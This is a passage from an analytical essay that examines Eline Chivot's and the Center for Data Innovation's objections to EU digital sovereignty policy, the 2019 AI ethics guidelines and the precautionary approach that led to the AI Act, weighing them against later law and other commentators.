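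This argument has become more persuasive since Chivot left the Center. EUISS, the EU's security research institute, wrote that American dominance of the European cloud market creates "structural dependencies" and puts the confidentiality of European data at risk, and that Donald Trump's re-election was changing European priorities. The German chancellor and the French president attended a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025 (pictured on the cover of the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty*, 2026).

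Many supporters of sovereignty also reject the isolation that Chivot warned about. Tech Policy Press' *The sovereignty narratives that don't help Europe* argues that European suppliers should win a larger share of European demand, so that Europe keeps more of the profits and has more say over its technology. It rules out excluding foreign companies or trying to replace all American ones. Chivot's objections to localisation don't answer this argument, although her doubts about whether European suppliers could compete still apply.

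The Commission published a "tech sovereignty package" on 3 June 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Does Europe really have a plan for tech sovereignty*, the goal is for Europe to develop and control key technologies while relying less on non-EU providers. Shortly before the package's release, *EU*, an analysis by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, described a proposed cloud and AI law that would steer public bodies towards EU-based providers for sensitive and strategic uses. The proposal is closer to what Chivot feared than anything she quoted from the 2020 strategy, though it would still leave private companies free to choose their suppliers.

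The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, took a reasonable position between Chivot's and the Commission's. It considered a plan by some member states to reserve the highest level of cloud security certification for companies that are headquartered in the EU and store European data there. It called Europe's concerns legitimate and said that critics who dismissed them as protectionism were wrong, but it thought the restriction would be costly and counterproductive.

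Others have given advice similar to Chivot's on where to invest. The Oxford Internet Institute recommends scientific AI, quantum technologies and fusion energy, where no country has an unassailable lead yet. LSE's *Can Europe achieve digital sovereignty?* (2025) discusses an article by Bob Hancké and Angela Garcia Calvo, who also prefer future growth areas to those in which Europe is already behind. This advice is sensible if the goal is economic growth, but it doesn't protect a hospital or ministry that depends on an American cloud provider today.

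### Allies and rivals

Chivot proposed an alliance of democracies as an alternative to self-reliance. In her May 2020 response, she named China as Europe's "real adversary" and argued that the EU should trade freely in digital services with democratic countries while excluding undemocratic systems. She also warned that barriers could provoke retaliation. The United States relied largely on the European companies Ericsson and Nokia for its 5G networks, and it might build up its own suppliers if Europe shut out American cloud companies.

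An alliance can be compatible with sovereignty. In the same month, MERICS (2020), a German research institute that studies China, argued that cooperating with technologically advanced democracies was the way to achieve it. But this depends on the allies being reliable, which many Europeans now doubt. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Future Cloud and AI Policies* (2025), a submission from the Center without Chivot, still recommends combining homegrown innovation with "strategic cooperation with trusted partners like the United States".

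The 2019 report argued that countries compete for market share and military strength in AI, so some will lose, but that scientific research and many uses of AI in health, education and the environment can benefit everyone. This partly reconciles describing AI as a race between nations with telling Europe not to worry about depending on the United States. On this view, a European manufacturer that rents American computing power may become more competitive because it gets a better service at a lower price, so Europe can try to win in manufacturing without also trying to win in cloud computing.

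This reasoning works for ordinary goods, but the same report explains why some technologies are different. In 2018, the United States banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer. ZTE nearly collapsed because it depended on American chips. The report concluded that countries with a weak chip industry can be vulnerable to other countries' decisions, and warned even the United States against relying on foreign suppliers for the best supercomputers.

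*Who Is Winning the AI Race* contains no hardware recommendations for the EU, although the EU scored only 1.5 out of 10 points in that category. Chivot partly filled this gap in May 2020, when she supported the Commission's investment in high-performance computing. She called the technology important for national security and suggested that the EU work on it with Japan and the United States. Her only argument for building European capacity in supercomputers but not in cloud services was that it was too late to catch up in the cloud.

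## Her objections to ethics guidelines and precautionary AI rules

Chivot also criticised the EU's policy on AI itself, first the voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019 and then the binding rules that the Commission began to plan in 2020. She thought both exaggerated the dangers of AI and would lead Europe to develop and use less of it.

### The five objections to the draft guidelines

In February 2019, Chivot and Castro sent the expert group the Center for Data Innovation's *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*. They welcomed the group's diversity and the voluntary nature of the guidelines but made five objections.

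They found the draft's tone too negative. They called the expert group's statement that AI's benefits outweigh its risks "damning with faint praise", because the group also claimed, without giving evidence, that AI interferes with democratic processes. They expected serious harm to be rare, since existing laws already cover most uses of AI and companies want to protect their reputations. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the expert group, wrote in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that more than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and that some found its tone too negative and others too optimistic.

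They also complained that the group neglected adoption. They argued that Europe can't influence AI ethics worldwide unless it leads in developing and using AI, so the guidelines should have said more about investment, skills and GDPR reform. But the group had accepted their main point. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) stated that Europe could spread its ethical approach only "when competitive at global level". The Commission had also asked the group for separate recommendations on policy and investment, which came out in June 2019.

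Chivot and Castro also rejected the idea that using more AI means accepting more bias and inequality. They wanted the group to consider how AI could make decisions fairer, for example by reducing gender bias in recruitment, and to check whether companies had fixed the problems critics reported. The draft did acknowledge that humans are biased and that AI can help them notice it. The group was more concerned with conflicts between ethical principles. Checking a model for bias, for instance, may require personal data that privacy rules protect. Smuha reports that commenters asked for guidance on such conflicts, and that the group added a section on them. The group advises against going ahead with a system in its current form if there is no ethically acceptable compromise.

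The other two objections, to the group's claims about trust and to its transparency and explainability requirements, rest on premises that need examining.

### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Chivot and Castro criticized the draft for treating explainability as a form of transparency. They defined transparency as disclosing an algorithm's code, its data or both. Explainability means that the people who use an algorithm can understand it, either because the operator describes how it works or because it can output reasons for its results. A bank that published its credit model's code would be transparent, but an applicant it refused probably still wouldn't understand why.

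They opposed mandatory transparency because competitors could copy published code, giving companies less reason to invest in research. This is a good argument against publishing code, but the draft's summary instead called for developers to make systems auditable and, as far as possible, to make decisions traceable to the data and models behind them. A company can do this without showing its code to competitors.

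They were less hostile to explainability. They wrote that explainable AI would be "enormously beneficial" in areas such as medical diagnosis and court decisions, and they praised American government research on it. They wanted the EU to fund similar research and to require explanations only where they matter at least as much as accuracy.

Their alternative to both was algorithmic accountability. Operators would need controls to verify that their systems work as intended and to find and correct harmful results. The bank could compare its model's predictions with actual defaults, check whether the model wrongly refuses some groups more often than others, and retrain it if so. The bank would be responsible, not the developer who sold it the model.

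This standard is useful because it concerns results, and a bank can meet it even with a model that nobody can fully explain. But the operator checks its own work. An applicant who suspects a mistake gets no reasons and no way to challenge the result, and a regulator can't verify the bank's tests without its records. The expert group's accountability requirement included outside audits and redress for people harmed, as well as finding and reporting negative effects.

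### The comparison with human decisions

Chivot and Castro argued that transparency and explainability requirements hold algorithms to a standard that "simply does not exist for human decisions". People often never learn, for example, why a university or employer rejected them. Chivot and Castro also argued, and repeated in their GDPR report, that humans can be more opaque and biased than algorithms.

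They were right that human decisions get too little scrutiny, but they overstated the difference, because some human decisions already have to meet legal standards. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Under EU equality law, a job applicant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can make the employer prove that there was none.

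An algorithm is also easier to test than a person. An auditor can change an applicant's sex, leave everything else the same and see whether the model's answer changes. A loan officer can't repeat a decision without remembering the first one. This supports the claim that algorithms could be fairer than people, but it also supports giving auditors access to the model, because an outsider can't run the test otherwise.

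The comparison with humans is most persuasive when it concerns safety. Chivot and Castro pointed out that a literal duty never to harm anyone would rule out self-driving cars that injure some people, even if they caused far fewer injuries than human drivers. The Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), an Irish think tank, later found a similar gap in the White Paper. The IIEA's *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* warned that developers might avoid building systems safer than humans if the rules didn't specify how to judge the systems' remaining mistakes.

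Chivot and Castro were too confident that mistakes would correct themselves. They wrote that companies can quickly reduce bias and that this happens in virtually all identified cases "in the marketplace". But some of the most important decisions are made outside a market, by agencies that people can't leave for a competitor. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a risk-scoring algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for checks and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud over several years.

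### Trust and adoption

The expert group hoped that ethical rules would make people trust AI and therefore use it more, and that Europe could develop "a unique brand of AI". Chivot and Castro called this wishful thinking. They argued that people adopt AI because it is good, cheap and useful, and that Europeans trust digital technology about as much as Americans do, despite Europe's stricter privacy law. Chivot made the same point in her "losing strategy" comment to Fortune, adding that "a hyper focus on ethics will make the perfect the enemy of the good", as ITIF quotes her.

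One of the group's two claims was that customers will prefer European AI because it is more ethical. Chivot had good reason to doubt this. If strict privacy law hasn't made Europeans more trusting than Americans, strict AI rules may not either. European companies would also gain little advantage at home if foreign competitors had to follow the same rules, and Smuha reports that commenters wanted the framework to cover all AI used in Europe, wherever it came from.

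The other claim is that people will avoid AI they distrust. Chivot and Castro accepted that people need a baseline level of trust, but they didn't say what that level is or what could push trust below it. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argued in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could destroy the trust the industry needs to grow. Comparing average trust in Europe and America doesn't answer this argument.

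Trust may also affect how much regulation people want. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, cites research by David and colleagues in which people who trusted technology companies more preferred to let those companies regulate themselves. A company that loses the public's trust may therefore face stricter laws even if its sales don't fall.

### Disclosure and long-term risks

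The draft guidelines proposed giving people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chivot and Castro wanted the group to remove this right because they thought it implied that AI is inherently risky. They predicted that such a rule would seem outdated in a decade or two, when AI would be part of everyday life.

But people can have other reasons for wanting to know. Someone who complains to a company may want to know whether anyone there has read the complaint, and someone who confides in a chatbot may want to know that it isn't a person. The group kept hidden AI systems on its list of concerns. The AI Act now requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. That exception partly answers Chivot and Castro, since an app that everyone recognises as AI doesn't need a notice.

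They also asked the group to leave out long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed humans at any kind of problem. They thought such risks were "closer to science fiction than science", and quoted the head of a robotics company who compared accidentally building a dangerous AI to accidentally building a space station from Lego. If the group kept the risks, they wanted it to describe the possible long-term benefits too.

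According to Smuha, no other subject caused as much disagreement within the group, which debated it until the last hour of its last meeting. Most members accepted that long-term risks matter in general but disagreed about whether this was one of them.

Lawmakers later took the more cautious side. The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The rules cover more than general intelligence, but the Act's introductory text mentions losing control of a model. The argument from science fiction is still used in the United States. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the industry group Chamber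 of Progress used it against a California AI safety bill.

### The precautionary and innovation principles

Much of Chivot's criticism of the White Paper was about the precautionary principle, which has several versions. Under the weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong version, anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must show that it is safe. The most extreme version forbids the activity until there is scientific proof that it will cause no damage.

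The innovation principle also has weak and strong versions. The weak version requires policymakers to consider how a new rule would affect innovation. The EU has had such a principle since 2016, according to Bhatti's later article from the Center, *Wake up, Europe. It's Time to Get Serious About Innovation*. Under the strong version, governments allow new technologies by default and intervene only if there is a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. Castro and McLaughlin defended a strong version for AI in 2019.

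Critics of precaution usually attack its strong version. ITIF defined it as the idea that innovations "must be proven safe before they are deployed", and Bhatti describes it as restricting technologies that pose "any hypothetical risk". This version is hard to defend because a rule against any risk would forbid both using a medical AI system and banning it, since a ban can also lead to deaths.

The weak versions are compatible, because both require policymakers to compare the cost of blocking a harmless system with the cost of allowing a harmful one. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, makes the comparison exact. A regulator should intervene if

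*likelihood ratio > (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of wrongly blocking ÷ cost of wrongly allowing)*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is harmless. Suppose the regulator believes that one in ten systems of a certain kind is harmful. If wrongly allowing a system is as bad as wrongly restricting one, the regulator should intervene only when the ratio is above 9, which requires strong evidence of harm. If wrongly allowing a system is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.45, so the regulator should intervene even if the evidence points slightly towards safety. Useless evidence has a ratio of 1, so the regulator should allow the system in the first case and restrict it in the second.

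The harm from a mistaken restriction also depends on the measure. Asking a company to keep records does much less harm than banning its product, so it takes less evidence to justify.

### The White Paper and the roadmap

The White Paper generally treated a system as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way likely to cause significant risks. Some uses, including recruitment, would always count as high-risk. According to the IIEA's summary, the five requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, technical robustness and human oversight.

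Chivot first said that the plan could "deter or delay investment" and raise compliance costs, in comments the IIEA quotes from the *Financial Times*. In her June 2020 response, she called the conformity assessments "onerous and counterproductive" and some of the requirements unrealistic. She also thought the Commission paid too little attention to data quality, although one of the five requirements was about training data. She wanted a "proportionate approach based on the innovation principle", with more legal certainty and more dialogue with industry.

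The full response set a higher bar for new rules than the word "proportionate" suggests. In a passage that Ambur (2020) quoted on a web standards mailing list, the Center recommended relying on voluntary industry practices and said the Commission should consider new rules only in high-risk cases "where there is clear evidence of consumer harm". This is close to the strong innovation principle, because a system's potential for serious harm wouldn't be enough to justify a rule.

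Chivot's colleagues in Washington had made the more detailed case against conformity assessment two days earlier. ITIF's *Response to the Public Consultation for the European Commission’s White Paper* (2020) argued that a testing system designed for physical goods such as toys might not work for AI. It warned that companies might have to disclose their source code, and that foreign companies would need approval from testing bodies based in the EU. It also cited the EU's recent medical device rules, for which there were too few technical standards and testing bodies.

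The IIEA agreed that a single test before sale has limited value for systems that keep learning. But the Commission had already said that such systems might need repeated assessments. The limits of a single test are a good reason to add checks after a system's release rather than to skip the one before sale.

Evidence from the GDPR gives some support to Chivot's warning about investment. American investors made 13 per cent fewer venture capital deals in the EU after the law took effect, according to Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), but the decline later eased. This suggests that new rules can delay investment more than they permanently deter it.

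Other critics thought the White Paper was too lenient. In a June 2020 opinion, the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a more nuanced way of classifying risks and supported a moratorium on automated recognition of people in public spaces. According to the IIEA, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, wrote that the paper "fails to seriously appreciate the risks".

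The Commission's roadmap of July 2020 set out four options:

1. Encourage industry to regulate itself, without a new law.
2. Create a voluntary label for trustworthy AI.
3. Set binding requirements for (a) one category of AI, such as remote biometric identification, (b) all high-risk AI, or (c) all AI.
4. Combine these options according to the level of risk.

Chivot commented on each option for the Center in *Response to the European Commission's Roadmap on Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. She doesn't name a favourite in the summary, but her June position was closest to the first option. EPIC, an American privacy group, supported option 3c in its *Feedback to the European Commission Inception Impact Statement* (2020). It wanted binding duties for every use of AI, in both the public and private sectors, and rights that consumers could enforce.

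### The cost of waiting for evidence

The best reply to Chivot is that clear evidence of harm often arrives too late. A company whose music service recommends the wrong songs can correct the problem with little harm done, but if a hospital's AI system misses cancers, some patients will die before anyone has the evidence. Requiring the same proof in both cases ignores how much more harm the hospital's mistake would do.

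Governments also face what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but its harms are hardest to predict then. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers may depend on it. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the AI Act as a response to this dilemma because it sets rules early but includes flexible measures such as regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, companies test systems under supervision, which can limit the damage from a mistake while regulators collect the kind of evidence Chivot asked for.

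Eguiluz and Laukyte go too far in calling regulation the foundation of innovation, since a badly designed rule can be expensive and protect nobody. Chivot reasonably demanded proportionate rules, but she was wrong to require proof of harm before any new rule, even in high-risk cases.

### What became law

In 2019, Chivot and Castro warned that the voluntary guidelines might become "backdoor regulation". The ideas did become binding, but this happened openly, and the expert group's June 2019 recommendations already suggested considering mandatory audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. Much of what Chivot opposed is now in the AI Act, usually in a narrower form than she feared.

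| Issue | Position of Chivot or the Center | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Remove the requirement | Providers must do so unless it is obvious |
| Explanations | Require them only where accuracy isn't more important | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI |
| Source code | No forced disclosure | No duty to publish it, but authorities can demand access in some cases |
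| Human oversight | Avoid special review duties for algorithms | High-risk systems must allow for it |
| Conformity assessment | Rely on voluntary practices | High-risk systems must pass one, but many providers can do it themselves |
| Long-term risks | Leave them out of the guidelines | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |

The Act doesn't follow the strong precautionary principle, since most AI systems need no assessment before sale and providers of high-risk systems must reduce risks only to an acceptable level. Compliance can still be expensive. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, an analysis from the British research institute BISI, puts the annual cost at about €52,000 per high-risk system, plus €193,000 to €330,000 to set up quality management. It also cites estimates that between 18 and 58 per cent of systems could count as high-risk, compared with earlier projections of 5 to 15 per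 cent. Because the range is so wide, nobody can yet say how much the Act will cost in total.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until the necessary standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay was still a proposal in January 2026, when Funcas wrote that it would probably improve enforcement and legal certainty. The Commission proposed it because the standards weren't finished, a problem close to the one ITIF had warned about in 2020.
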